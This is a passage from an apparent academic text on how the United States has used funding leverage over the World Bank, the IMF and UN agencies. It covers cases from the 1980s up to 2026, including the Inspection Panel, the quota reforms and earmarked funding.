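In June 1983 environmental groups told a House subcommittee about the damage done by projects that the Bank and the regional development banks had financed. The best-known of these projects became a highway in the Brazilian state of Rondônia. Settlers poured in along the road, cleared large areas of forest and brought diseases that were deadly to the indigenous people, according to BYU News' *Study finds World Bank 'greener,' despite critics' claims*. Campaigners took the case to Senator Robert Kasten, a Wisconsin Republican whose subcommittee approved US funding for the Bank, and in 1985 the Bank suspended disbursements on its loans for the project.

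Barber Conable, a former Republican congressman, became president of the Bank in 1986. The next year he created a central environment department and admitted that the Bank had made mistakes in Rondônia. In 1989 the Bank made environmental assessments mandatory for projects likely to do serious harm. Staff who approved loans could ignore the new department, but it was easier to check whether a project had an assessment.

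But people living near a project could seldom see the assessment. In December 1989 Congress passed an amendment by Nancy Pelosi, a California Democrat. Starting two years later, the American director could not vote for a project with significant environmental effects unless the assessment had been available to the board and the public for at least 120 days. Most loans would still pass if the United States abstained, but the Bank's largest shareholder would have regularly declined to support its loans while the Bank was asking Congress for money. In 1991 the Bank strengthened its own assessment rules. Schwarz (2019), policy director of the Bank Information Center, a group that campaigns on the Bank's projects, told Congress that the law had given affected people unprecedented access to information.

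Other donors also moved in this direction. In February 1993 a British minister told Parliament that the Pelosi amendment was a matter for the US government (Hansard 1993). He added that donors to IDA's tenth replenishment had just made their own recommendation to the directors about assessments that borrowers had published at home.

### The dam on the Narmada

In 1985 the Bank agreed to lend India $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada River, whose reservoir would flood the homes of about 100,000 people. Villagers protested, and campaigners brought their evidence to Washington, where the House committee that oversees the Bank held a hearing on the project.

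In 1991 Conable commissioned an independent review of the dam. Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme, and Thomas Berger, a former Canadian judge, reported in June 1992 that nobody had planned properly for resettlement or the environmental damage. They advised the Bank to "step back" from the project. That October the directors for the United States, Japan, Germany and several other donors voted to stop lending, but lost. The Bank gave India six months to meet a list of conditions. In March 1993 India gave up the rest of the loan, and later finished the dam with its own money.

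In 1992 an internal task force led by Willi Wapenhans, a vice-president of the Bank, reported a "steady deterioration" in the performance of the Bank's projects, which made the dam look less like an exception. The World Bank Inspection Panel (2018) describes the "approval culture" he found, in which the Bank rewarded staff for pushing through as many projects as possible, without enough attention to whether it could carry them out. This was secretariat drift, although governments that wanted large loans quickly had encouraged it.

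### The Panel and the tenth replenishment

In 1993 campaigners proposed an independent appeals commission and closely followed the Bank's deliberations, according to a dated list of documents kept by American University Washington College of Law. Lori Udall of the Environmental Defense Fund and two lawyers made the proposal on 29 April and revised it in June. On 23 August a group of campaigners sent the Clinton administration comments on the Bank's own paper. On 20 September they commented on the Bank's draft resolution, two days before the directors approved the final one.

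Senator Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, wrote to the Bank's president, Lewis Preston, on 7 June to ask for a permanent, independent commission and a more open disclosure policy. Barney Frank of Massachusetts, who chaired the House subcommittee that authorized IDA money, invited people harmed by Bank projects to testify while the subcommittee considered IDA's tenth replenishment. The Bank's directors created the Inspection Panel on 22 September and adopted a new information policy eight days later.

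Congress kept up the pressure after the vote. The college's list includes an article of 25 September headed "House Panel Cuts Contribution To Put Heat on World Bank". Congress then authorized two years of the American contribution instead of three, so the third year's money depended on what the Bank did next. In April 1995, Matthew McHugh was still urging the Bank's incoming president, James Wolfensohn, to visit legislators, and hoped they would take up the authorization for the third year (*A Second Day of Meetings on the Hill*, 1995).

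Schwarz credits Frank with ensuring that the Panel was created. She has some stake in this account because Chad Dobson, the founder of her organization, signed two of the 1993 memos. The college's list also includes a Bank draft resolution for an inspection panel, dated 5 April, more than three weeks before Udall's proposal and two months before Leahy's letter. Some directors evidently already wanted an inspection body. Congress probably had more effect on how soon the Panel began and how independent it was than on whether the Bank would have one.

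The formula for threats helps explain why the Bank agreed. The United States had pledged about $3.75 billion over three years, or $1.25 billion a year. The Panel's most expensive recent year cost $4.1 million, according to U.S. Treasury (2019). Based on that cost alone, the Panel was worth accepting if the Bank saw even a 0.4% chance of losing one year's contribution. The true value of *V* was higher because management also feared delay and embarrassment, and borrowers disliked outside scrutiny. But even if *V* had been a hundred times higher, the Bank would still have been justified in conceding to a credible threat.

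### What the Panel can and cannot do

The World Bank (1993) resolution provides for an Inspection Panel of three members of different nationalities. The president nominates them after consulting the directors, who appoint them. Members report to the directors instead of management and can never work for the Bank afterwards.

Two or more people in a borrowing country can file a request with the Panel if they believe the Bank has broken its own policies and that this has harmed or will harm them. Management replies, and the Panel then checks whether the request is eligible and recommends whether to investigate. The Panel can investigate only if the directors authorize it. If they do, it interviews staff, examines files, visits the site and reports on whether the Bank followed its rules.

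The Panel judges the Bank's conduct, so it cannot rule against the borrowing government. It also cannot stop a project or order compensation. Its mandate covers the IBRD and IDA but not the Bank's private-sector arm, the International Finance Corporation, which has a separate complaints office.

The first request to the Panel, in 1994, concerned the Arun III dam in Nepal. Wolfensohn withdrew the Bank from that project in August 1995, after the Panel investigated. A 1995 request from Rondônia concerned a loan intended partly to repair the damage of the 1980s. The Panel recommended an investigation, but the directors, whose approval it needed, refused. In 1999 they agreed that they would normally accept such recommendations.

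By Schwarz's count, the Panel received 133 requests from July 2013 to late 2019, registered 22 and completed eight investigation reports. She cites the figures to show that the flood of complaints some Bank staff had feared never came, but they also show that few complaints lead to a finding. One investigation documented the sexual exploitation of dozens of girls in Uganda in connection with a road the Bank had financed. The Bank then paid for schooling, counselling and legal help for many of them, and changed its policies on such abuse.

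For most of its history the Panel could not check whether management kept its promises after an investigation. Accountability Counsel argues in its *2017-2020 Inspection Panel Toolkit Reform Process* that this led management to misrepresent what it had done. People affected by the Bujagali dam, also in Uganda, complained to the Panel four times in nearly twenty years, and many were still waiting for compensation in 2019. In September 2020 the directors gave the Panel a limited power to verify management's actions and set up a separate service through which complainants and borrowers can negotiate.

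### Whether lending changed

Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney, two American political scientists, asked whether pressure had changed the Bank's lending as a whole, which an investigation of one project cannot show. In their 2003 paper, *Delegation to International Organizations*, they applied the principal-agent idea to the Bank and argued that members who act together can correct it through staff selection, monitoring, procedural checks and contracts. They sorted every loan from 1980 to 2000 into traditional, agriculture, finance, social or environmental lending.

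In 1980, traditional projects such as roads and dams made up almost half of the World Bank's portfolio. By 1998, social and environmental projects were the most common types. According to BYU News, the university news service that publicized Nielson's work, lending improved significantly after 1985 and 1992, when congressional leaders threatened to withdraw funding.

The timing is consistent with a response to pressure, but also with other causes. The Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992 made environmental projects more attractive to borrowers as well as donors. Private investors also began to finance more infrastructure in developing countries during the 1990s, which reduced demand for the Bank's traditional loans.

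In *World Bank Environmental Reform* (2005), Gutner accepted that principal-agent theory was useful here but criticized the methods and data. An increase in loans labelled environmental could hide weak performance, because the label does not show whether a project helped or whether the Bank's other projects did less harm. Her longer article, *Explaining the Gaps between Mandate and Performance* (2005), described the Bank's environmental record as uneven despite repeated reforms and traced this partly to governments, which give the Bank complex, conflicting tasks.

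Figures from the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group support her concern about labels. The Bank approved seven directly environmental projects in 1993 and thirteen in 2000, but their total value fell by 9%, from $564 million to $514 million. In 1996 it had approved fifteen, worth $1,072 million, so the trend also depends heavily on the years chosen.

Nielson and Tierney (2005) replied in *Theory, Data, and Hypothesis Testing*, defending their contribution and offering solutions to the research problems Gutner had raised. In *Greenwashing or Mainstreaming?*, Powers, Roberts and Tierney (2009) returned to the question with better data. They used the budgets inside project documents from 1994 to 2007, which can reveal environmental spending within a road or power loan. They found no increase in this spending, even after the Bank adopted its first environment strategy in 2001, although its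 general statements about the environment multiplied. However, projects whose documents discussed the environment more did spend more on it.

This later study suggests that the change Nielson and Tierney found came mostly from adding new kinds of loans, and that ordinary loans reflected the new priority much less. The study begins after the main reforms, so it cannot show that lending stayed the same in 1985 or 1992.

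### Who usually gets reforms at the Bank

The United States obtained new rules while the Bank's projects were doing badly. In a 2020 conference draft, *In the Shadow of Intervention*, Carnegie and Clark examined whether performance generally affects who benefits from reform. They collected 108 reforms at the IBRD from 1944 to 2018 and kept the 67 that clearly favoured particular member states, mostly through larger shareholdings or more votes.

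In ordinary times, an alliance with the United States raised a country's chance of benefiting in a given year by about two percentage points, a large increase given that the average chance was only about 2%. Carnegie and Clark argue that Bank staff favour American allies without being told to, because they know the United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, could intervene.

Non-allies gained when the Bank's evaluators gave projects in their territory low ratings on a six-point scale. The proposed reason is that these countries might otherwise stop cooperating or build rival banks. The draft puts the effect at 1.5 percentage points per step on the scale, but that is the difference between the effects for non-allies and allies. The coefficients imply that a non-ally's own chance falls by only about 0.6 points when its projects improve by one step.

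Carnegie and Clark's evidence is fragile because about three quarters of their country-years were missing some data, which they filled in statistically, and the results disappeared when they dropped the incomplete cases. They also excluded IDA, the source of Congress's leverage, and reforms such as the Panel that do not clearly favour one group of states. Their study is therefore most useful as support for the broader idea that failure makes the Bank more willing to concede, which the Wapenhans review also suggests.

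### Why this attempt worked

Leahy and the campaigners asked for something the directors could adopt in one vote, and anyone could tell whether they had done so. The earlier demands for less politicization at UNESCO and weighted votes at the UN each lacked at least one of these features.

The Bank's voting rules also helped the donors. Rich countries hold most of the votes, so they did not face a hostile majority like the one that defeated the United States at UNESCO. When the donors split over Narmada in October 1992, management kept the loan in place. A year later they agreed on the Panel, and the borrowing countries could not have outvoted them.

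The replenishment cycle allowed Congress to use its threat more than once. A legislature can authorize two years of money and review the results before providing the third, whereas a state that leaves an organization has little left to threaten. Lawmakers continued to use this method after the Panel campaign. At a 2002 U.S. House hearing, the chair described a plan to make $100 million of the second year's IDA money and $200 million of the third year's depend on results in areas such as health and education.

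Campaigners supplied evidence from the project sites, which a distant legislature usually lacks. Political scientists call this kind of supervision a "fire alarm" because the overseer waits for affected people to complain instead of checking every project. Frank had perhaps a few staff members to watch billions of dollars in lending, but Indian villagers knew whether anyone had offered them land. The Panel gave affected people a permanent way to complain.

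A cut in IDA money would mainly have hurt poor countries that had nothing to do with the dam. The American government can also use the leverage for whatever it wants at the time, and since 2025 the Treasury has pressed the Bank to finance more fossil fuel projects.

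## The US Treasury, Congress and the IMF, 1980s–2026

Congress had leverage over the World Bank because IDA needs new money every three years. The IMF asks its members for money far less often because it lends out again what borrowers repay. But members cannot enlarge the IMF without American consent, and the U.S. Code's *Congressional authorization needed for certain actions* forbids the president to agree to a larger American quota unless Congress authorizes it by law. The Treasury also influences individual loans and the IMF's daily work, usually without a vote.

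### Votes and the veto

A member's quota is the amount it subscribes to the Fund. The quota determines most of the member's votes and limits how much it can borrow. Each member has one vote for every 100,000 SDR of quota (the SDR is the Fund's unit of account, worth roughly $1.40). Members also receive equal numbers of basic votes, which make up about 5.5% of all votes. Basic votes slightly increase the voting share of small members and reduce that of large ones, so the United States has about 17.4% of the quotas but 16.49% of the votes.

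A loan needs only a simple majority, so the United States cannot block one alone. The most important decisions need 85% of all votes. They include amendments to the Fund's treaty and, according to the IMF's account of its quotas, any change in quotas. The other 190 members hold 83.51% of the votes, so none of these decisions can pass without the United States.

The veto is more useful to the United States for blocking decisions than for passing them. The United States needs the support of members holding about 40% of the remaining votes to win a simple majority, but 82% to reach an 85% majority. In 2002 the economist Dennis Leech measured this effect with an index of how often a member's vote could decide the outcome. According to *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), he found that the United States' power was much greater than its share of the votes, but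 fell steeply as the required majority rose. The countries of the European Union hold about a quarter of the votes, so together they could also block a major decision.

### How the Treasury influences a loan

A government that wants to borrow first negotiates the amount and conditions, such as a smaller budget deficit, with a team of Fund staff. Once they agree, management takes the proposal to the executive board of 25 directors, which seldom holds a formal vote and almost never rejects a loan that management recommends. A government that wants different terms therefore has to say so before the board meets.

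The Treasury is well placed to do this. Its officials talk to the staff and management during the negotiations, and the Fund's headquarters are a few blocks away in Washington. By custom, a European heads the Fund and an American holds the second post, and in practice the Treasury chooses that American.

Mexico's 1995 crisis shows how quickly this can work. Congress would not approve the loan guarantees President Clinton had proposed, so the Treasury turned to the Fund. The Fund's management raised a planned loan from $7.8 billion to $17.8 billion with almost no notice to the board. Several European directors abstained in protest, but the loan went through.

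American influence can also make the Fund's terms harsher. In *The Chastening* (2001), the journalist Paul Blustein describes how David Lipton, a senior Treasury official, flew to Seoul in late 1997 while Fund staff were negotiating with South Korea. The programme included measures to open Korea's financial markets that the Treasury had wanted for years. Critics such as the economist Martin Feldstein thought Korea did not need them to end the crisis.

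### What the lending record shows

Strom Thacker's *The High Politics of IMF Lending* (1999) tested whether such cases are typical. It compared the UN General Assembly votes of 87 developing countries from 1985 to 1994 with American votes on resolutions that the State Department considered important. After controlling for economic conditions, it found that countries whose votes had moved toward the American position were more likely to receive a loan. How closely they already agreed with Washington mattered less. The pattern did not weaken when the Cold War ended.

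A weakness of this design is that governments often change their foreign and economic policies together. A new government that votes with Washington may also be more willing to accept the Fund's conditions, so it might have received a loan even without American help.

*Politics and IMF Conditionality* (Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland, 2015) reduced this problem by studying temporary members of the UN Security Council. These countries serve two-year terms and are often chosen by regional rotation, for reasons that have little to do with their need for a loan. Across 314 Fund programmes in 101 countries from 1992 to 2008, countries on the Council received about 30% fewer conditions. This is good evidence that politics affects the terms, although France, Britain and Japan also wanted Council votes and could have asked for the same favours.

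Randall Stone's *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (2008) examined how many policy areas the Fund's conditions covered in programmes from 1992 to 2002, to find out when Washington intervenes. It found that the staff had considerable freedom in ordinary cases, and that the United States obtained lighter conditions mainly when a country it cared about was in serious financial trouble. His book *Controlling Institutions* (2011) explains why other members accept this. The United States takes fewer formal votes than its power would justify, and in return the others let it override normal procedure when its vital interests are at stake. The arrangement lasts only if Washington does so sparingly.

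Mark Copelovitch (2010) thinks this gives the United States too much credit. In *Master or Servant?* he studied 197 IMF loans to 47 countries from 1984 to 2003, and treated the five largest shareholders then (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and France) as acting together. The size and terms of the loans varied with how much those countries' banks had lent to the borrower, and with how much that lending differed among the five. When the five had little at stake or disagreed, the staff had more say.

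The staff also have their own preferences. Stephen Nelson (2014), in *Playing Favorites*, found that between 1980 and 2000 the Fund offered larger loans and easier terms to governments whose senior economic officials shared its staff's free-market views. Such governments may also vote with Washington, so some of what looks like American favouritism may be the staff's trust in like-minded officials. That explanation doesn't fit the Security Council result, because winning a seat doesn't make a country's officials more free-market.

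The studies support the claim that American influence on the Fund's lending is strongest in the cases Washington cares about most, while the staff decide much of the rest. Argentina is the obvious recent example of such a case. In 2018 the Fund approved the largest loan in its history for Argentina, with strong support from President Trump, and in 2021 its own evaluation concluded that the programme had not met its objectives. In April 2025 the Fund agreed to lend another $20 billion at American urging, according to GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions*.

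### What Congress asked for in 1983 and 1998

Congress has a say only when the Fund wants more money. In 1983, during the Latin American debt crisis, many legislators thought a quota increase would rescue banks that had lent recklessly. Congress approved the increase, but in the same law it told bank regulators to set minimum capital levels, a condition that did not concern the Fund. It also instructed the American director at the Fund to oppose loans to communist dictatorships.

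The conditions of 1998 did. The Clinton administration had asked for about $18 billion, most of it for the American part of a 45% quota increase, after the Asian crisis had drained the Fund's resources. Congress agreed that October, two months after Russia defaulted. Before any money moved, the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve had to certify that the Fund's main shareholders had publicly agreed to seek several changes:

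- The Fund would publish more of its documents, including the letters in which borrowers set out their promises.
- Borrowers would open their markets to trade and stop directing subsidized credit to favoured companies.
- Countries that had suddenly lost investors' confidence would pay at least three percentage points above the Fund's usual interest rate, and would repay quickly.

The G7 finance ministers made the required declaration before the end of the month. The part on interest rates described what the Fund already did, since in December 1997 it had created a new type of loan, first used for Korea, with a surcharge that started at three percentage points. Congress probably had more influence on the publication of Fund documents. In 1999 the Fund began releasing most borrowers' letters and ran a trial of publishing staff reports on members' economies. GAO reviewed the Treasury's efforts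 in 2001 and thought it difficult to credit any one country with a change in policy because the Fund's members decide by consensus.

The 1998 law also created a commission on the future of the international lenders, chaired by the economist Allan Meltzer. Eight of its eleven members signed the majority report in March 2000. They wanted the Fund to give up long-term lending to poor countries and lend only for short periods to sound economies in a crisis. They wanted the World Bank to stop lending to countries that could borrow on the markets, and to give the poorest countries grants instead of loans. The Fund abolished some little-used types of loan but kept its long-term lending to the poor. In 2002, after the Bush administration had pressed for grants, donors agreed to give about a fifth of IDA's money that way.

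In *Congressional Politics of Financing the International Monetary Fund* (2006), J. Lawrence Broz and Michael Hawes studied House votes on money for the Fund in 1983 and 1998. Members were more likely to support the Fund if they had received more campaign money from the large international banks, and if their districts had more highly skilled workers, who tend to gain from globalization. The banks may have given to politicians who already agreed with them. Either way, the demands Congress makes of the Fund reflect American constituencies, and people in the borrowing countries cannot vote in congressional elections.

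### Five years' wait for the 2010 reform

In December 2010 the Fund's members agreed to double total quotas and shift about six percentage points of quota share to fast-growing economies. China's share of the votes would rise from under 4% to about 6%. The reform needed the approval of members with 85% of the votes, so it could not take effect without the United States, and Congress did not approve it until December 2015.

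Congress was holding up a reform that would have required the United States to give up very little. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2015) found that the reform would not raise total American commitments, because the money would come out of a credit line the United States had already provided. The American share of the votes would fall slightly, but the United States would keep its veto.

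In return, Congress wanted the Fund to repeal an exemption from its rule on very large loans. Since 2002, a country seeking to borrow far above the normal limits had needed to show that it could very probably repay its debts. Greece could not show this in May 2010, so the board created an exemption for cases where refusing a loan might spread the crisis to other countries. It later used the exemption for Ireland and Portugal. The Fund removed the exemption on 20 January 2016, and the quota reform took effect six days later.

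As in 1998, Congress was demanding something the IMF's staff already favoured. The staff had criticized the exemption in a 2014 paper and proposed removing it in 2015. The law probably determined when the board acted, since European governments had reason to keep an exemption that had helped them. The Treasury had supported the Greek loan, so Congress was correcting the Treasury as well as the IMF.

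The delay gave other members a reason to build alternatives. In 2012 a group of countries, without the United States, promised to lend the Fund about $450 billion. China led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in January 2016. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in 2015 that Congress was partly to blame for the new bank. China probably had other reasons too, and the bank competes more with the World Bank than with the Fund.

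### The quota increase still waiting in 2026

In December 2023 members approved another quota increase on the terms proposed in the IMF's *Sixteenth General Review of Quotas* (2023). Every quota would rise by half, leaving members' shares unchanged. The United States has still not consented. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ* proposed giving members until 15 May 2026, and that month the Fund published a paper on a further extension. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) posted an amendment to the annual defence bill that would let the United States accept an increase of 41.5 billion SDR (roughly $58 billion).

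Approval would again cost the United States little. *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, from the Bretton Woods Committee, a group that supports the IMF, notes that the Treasury counts the quota as an interest-bearing reserve asset, so the increase needs no significant new budget outlays. Delay doesn't hurt the Fund much either, because the new quotas would mostly replace money it can already borrow from members. Kristalina Georgieva, the managing director, said in April that she was optimistic that Congress would approve the increase this year. She argued that it would make more of the Fund's $1 trillion in lending capacity immediately available, according to Reuters' *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026).

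The Treasury wants Congress to approve the increase. In *Statement by Mr. Bessent* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent repeated his commitment to it but said that any later change in shares must be based on a new formula. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* shows why, citing reports that the formula used in 2010 would now give China over seven more percentage points of the votes and take about 2.5 from the United States. That would leave the American share near 14%, below the 15% needed for a veto.

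### The Treasury's demands of 2025

On 22 April 2025 the Fund cut its forecast for American growth that year from 2.7% to 1.8%, largely because of President Trump's tariffs and the uncertainty they caused. In a speech the next day, Bessent called on the Fund and the World Bank to "step back from their sprawling and unfocused agendas", as quoted in Axios' *Bessent demands fixes at IMF and World Bank* (2025), and complained that the Fund spent too much on climate change, gender and social issues.

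He wanted the Fund to concentrate on economic stability and to criticize countries whose policies distort trade, above all China. He wanted the Bank to finance every kind of energy, including fossil fuels, and to stop lending to countries that no longer needed its loans. The Meltzer commission had made similar complaints twenty-five years earlier about the Fund's long-term lending and the Bank's lending to richer countries.

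By October 2026 both institutions had done a good deal of what he asked.

| Treasury demand | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fund drops climate and gender work | Climate and gender units merged into one on macro-financial and structural policy; some topics removed from the board's work programme; the trust that lends for climate needs remains |
| Fund criticizes trade imbalances | Fund has urged China to rely more on domestic consumption; Treasury wants more on exchange rates |
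| Bank drops its target of 45% of lending with climate benefits | Target retired in June 2026; climate plan extended |
| Bank finances all forms of energy | Ban on nuclear power lifted in 2025; ban on oil and gas extraction still formally in place |
| Bank stops lending to richer borrowers | Lending to China and Poland to end by about 2031 |
| Flat budgets | Both proposed no real growth in administrative budgets for the 2027 fiscal year; Treasury still wants board budgets frozen or cut |

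### How much of this was American pressure?

The Fund reorganized about five months after Bessent's speech. But do Rosario, in *IMF to revamp key unit as U.S. objects to climate, gender stance*, reports that the Biden administration also had doubts about the Fund's climate work. American pressure on this point therefore predates Bessent, although the Fund acted only after he spoke publicly.

The 2025 campaign had less to do with the plan to stop lending to China. China's annual borrowing from the Bank had already fallen from $2.4 billion in 2017 to $750 million in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *World Bank to phase out lending to China by 2031, source says*. The United States and other countries had pressed for years for the lending to end. The Bank and China agreed on a five-year phase-out that allows up to $2 billion of further loans.

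The climate target is the clearest case of American influence. The Bank adopted it in 2023 and exceeded it in fiscal 2025. Down To Earth's *World Bank drops 45 per cent climate finance target* reports that representatives of 19 of the 25 seats on the Bank's board had backed its climate goals, while those of the United States, Japan, India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait had not. Those six seats carry about a third of the votes, so the other nineteen could probably have kept the target by insisting on a vote. Instead they accepted a compromise that dropped the target, extended the climate plan indefinitely and ordered an independent evaluation. They presumably wanted to avoid a fight with the shareholder whose money and goodwill the Bank needs most, since the veto can't explain the result.

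It is too early to know whether the Bank's lending will change. Its climate finance was roughly $48 billion in the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Center for Global Development's *Climate at the IMF and World Bank*, down from $51 billion the year before. But that fiscal year ended on 30 June, one day after the Bank announced that it was dropping the target. The Bank will keep reporting the climate benefits of its projects, so outsiders will be able to see whether its lending changes.

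American influence on appointments and on what people are willing to say is harder to measure. In 2025 the Fund gave its second-highest post to Daniel Katz, who had been Bessent's chief of staff. GZERO Media reports that in 2026 the Fund dropped the economist Ricardo Reis as a candidate for chief economist after he criticized Trump's tariffs. The job went to Silvana Tenreyro, who had also criticized the tariffs, but less confrontationally. Some members reportedly felt pressure to avoid discussing climate at meetings.

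Washington does not get everything it wants, even on small matters. Before the October 2026 meetings in Bangkok, American officials pressed other members to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, in a joint statement. The final text used "advanced intelligence technologies", according to The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks*.

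The Treasury's other demands had not been fully met either. In his statement for those meetings, summarized in *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026), Bessent praised both institutions but wanted the Bank to formally end its ban on oil and gas extraction. He also warned that the Fund must speak up about distortive policies "or risk being sidelined".

### Whose drift?

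The staff promoted the climate and social work that Bessent calls "mission creep", but governments approved it. The Bretton Woods Project's *Future of IMF's climate work uncertain as climate crisis intensifies* (2025) reports that the Fund included climate in its 2021 review of how it monitors economies, and that its shareholders approved the trust for climate and pandemic lending in 2022. The United States was the largest of those shareholders, and the main change since then has been in the American government.

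Governments that voted for this work could fairly say that the drift began in 2025. The Bretton Woods Project, a British group critical of the IMF and the World Bank, makes that argument in *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up*, saying that the two institutions' voting rules have given the Trump administration a way to turn them into instruments of its own foreign policy. It adds that most borrowing countries want the rules reformed, while the G7 countries are largely content with them.

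Stone's account of the bargain suggests why this may also become a problem for the United States. Other members tolerated American intervention in emergencies such as Mexico's, but since 2025 the Treasury has used its influence on everyday matters, including research topics, lending targets and the wording of statements. If other members conclude that the Fund speaks for Washington, borrowers will have less reason to take its advice and creditors less reason to trust its judgement. Members with enough money could rely more on regional funds or on China, as some began to do while Congress held up the 2010 reform.

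The financial tools used at UNESCO and the UN worked only temporarily, because a state that stopped paying or left lost influence over time. At the IMF, the United States keeps its influence while remaining a member in good standing, and the other members have no comparable tool against it. They could end its veto only by shifting the quotas or lowering the 85% threshold, and both changes need 85% of the votes.

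## Earmarked funding, from the 1990s to the present

At most UN agencies, unlike at the IMF, large contributors have no extra votes, and the US Congress failed to obtain them in the 1980s. Donors instead got around the rule of one vote per country by holding down dues and giving extra money that the staff could spend only as the donor directed.

### From core money to project grants

Organizations receive money in four main forms, which leave them progressively less to decide.

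| Form | What the donor decides | What the organization decides |
|---|---|---|
| Core money | The amount, except for dues | Everything else, through its governing bodies |
| Thematic fund | A broad subject, such as malaria | Countries, projects and timing |
| Single-donor trust fund | The subject, and often the countries and activities | Details of individual projects |
| Project grant | One project, with a budget, a deadline and required reports | How to carry out the project |

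Core money includes dues and voluntary gifts without conditions. A thematic fund usually combines money from several donors, so none of them can trace its own contribution to a particular result. In a single-donor trust fund, one government negotiates the terms with the secretariat and receives its own reports.

Looser kinds of earmarking are less common. Contributions to the fairly flexible pooled funds that UN agencies share fell from $3.4 billion in 2021 to $2.8 billion in 2023, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financing the UNDS*. All earmarked money came to $41.0 billion in 2023. The UN Development Programme's *Funding Compendium 2025* shows that grants for a specific programme or project are still the agency's largest source of income.

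UNDP also received $825 million in 2025 from "vertical funds" such as the Global Environment Facility, which each raise money for one field and pay agencies to run projects. Each fund has its own steering committee, so neither UNDP's board nor its staff decides what the money is for.

### A contract instead of a vote

A government that wants the WHO to spend more of its members' dues on polio has to persuade the assembly, where it has one vote among more than 190. If it offers a grant earmarked for polio instead, it needs only the secretariat's agreement, and the other members cannot later move the money to something they consider more urgent. A private foundation, which has no vote, can also make such a grant.

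Earmarking at the UN began decades before its rapid growth in the 1990s, according to Graham's *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* (2024). The UN's early voluntary programmes prohibited earmarks. In the 1960s the Netherlands and Sweden offered money for specific purposes, and UN bodies began changing their rules to accept it. UNDP lifted its ban in 1967. The two governments wanted this money to add to their unrestricted gifts so that the UN could do more. About forty years later, donors were using the same rules to replace unrestricted gifts and limit what the UN did with their money.

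Graham argues that members would never have voted openly to move control from the assemblies to individual donors, but that small rule changes that brought in extra money met little opposition. In *Money and multilateralism*, she calls the result an "increasingly bilateral United Nations". Her evidence is strong on who has the formal power to allocate money, but weaker on how often donors use that power to obtain something the assembly would have refused.

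Earmarking lets a donor pay for work it wants, but unlike the other tools, it cannot stop work the donor dislikes if dues or another donor will pay for it. The United States, for example, could not have used an earmarked grant to keep Palestine out of UNESCO.

### An example with ten donors

Suppose an organization collects $100 million in dues and $400 million in earmarked money, $40 million from each of ten donors. Formally, its assembly directs the dues, a fifth of the total.

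In practice the assembly controls much less. Suppose the head office, the meetings of the governing bodies and other fixed costs take $60 million of the dues. Managing the earmarked projects costs 13% of their value, or $52 million, but donors allow only 8%, or $32 million. The organization pays the remaining $20 million from its dues, which leaves the assembly $20 million to allocate, or 4% of total income.

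Suppose one donor stops its grant, which had paid for most of a $50 million malaria programme. The organization's income falls by 8%, but the malaria programme loses 80% of its money. The assembly cannot take anything from the other nine donors' projects. The grant had also contributed $3.2 million to management costs, which the organization cannot cut at once, so the assembly's free money falls to $16.8 million. Restoring the programme to half its former size would take $15 million of that. If the donor also leaves the organization and had been paying a tenth of the dues, the assembly's free money falls to $6.8 million.

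Had the $40 million been core money, the assembly could have cut every programme by 8%, or closed the least useful ones.

The example also shows that earmarking gives a donor real control when the assembly has little core money to move in response. Suppose the assembly had planned to spend $15 million of its free money on malaria before the donor's offer. It could accept the grant and move the $15 million elsewhere, so that the donor's $40 million would add only $25 million to malaria work. An assembly with only $20 million to allocate can offset very little of a donor's preferences in this way.

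### How much UN money is earmarked

Earmarked money grew from almost nothing in 1990 to more than half of development organizations' resources in 2020, according to calculations by Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (2023).

They give three reasons for the change. After the Cold War, donors had less need to stay united and disagreed more about priorities. Donors also wanted aid to serve more purposes, such as reducing migration. And national parliaments and auditors asked what their government's money had achieved, a question nobody can answer about money that has gone into a common budget. Secretariats welcomed the new money because the number of organizations was growing faster than aid budgets.

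The table gives official figures for the whole UN system. The 2010 and 2023 figures come from the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation and UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financing the UN Development System* (2025), and the 2024 figures come from Tamonan's *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations* (2026).

| | 2010 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | $39.6 billion | $67.6 billion | $68.3 billion |
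| Dues | $13.3 billion | $13.8 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Earmarked money | $20.3 billion | $41.0 billion | $41.4 billion |
| Earmarked share of total | 51% | 61% | 61% |

The earmarked share peaked at 67% in 2022, when donors gave large sums in response to the war in Ukraine. Core money, including dues, fell from 44% of income in 2010 to 29% in 2023. Its dollar amount rose by about 13% over those years, from about $17 billion to $19.6 billion, while earmarked money doubled. Whether core money kept its value depends on the measure of inflation. US consumer prices rose by about 40%, but the price index used by the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation and UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office, which also accounts for exchange rates, rose by only about 9%.

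The assemblies' share is even smaller in development and humanitarian work. According to the United Nations' *Key Messages from the 2025 Report on Funding* (2025), core money made up 18.8% of the $45.6 billion that donors gave for this work in 2023.

Earmarked money is also less stable. Contributions for development and humanitarian work fell by nearly $9 billion in 2023, and the United Nations (2025) attributes 95% of the fall to earmarked money. The World Food Programme's earmarked income dropped by 40% that year, although it had been exceptionally high in 2022.

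### The WHO tries to reverse the trend

Dues paid for most of the WHO's work in its first decades. They provided about a fifth of its income by 2010 and only 15% by 2023, or $494 million out of $3.34 billion. Budget ceilings had kept dues almost flat for most of that time, so nearly all the growth in income came from voluntary contributions. Earmarked gifts made up 77% of the WHO's income in 2023.

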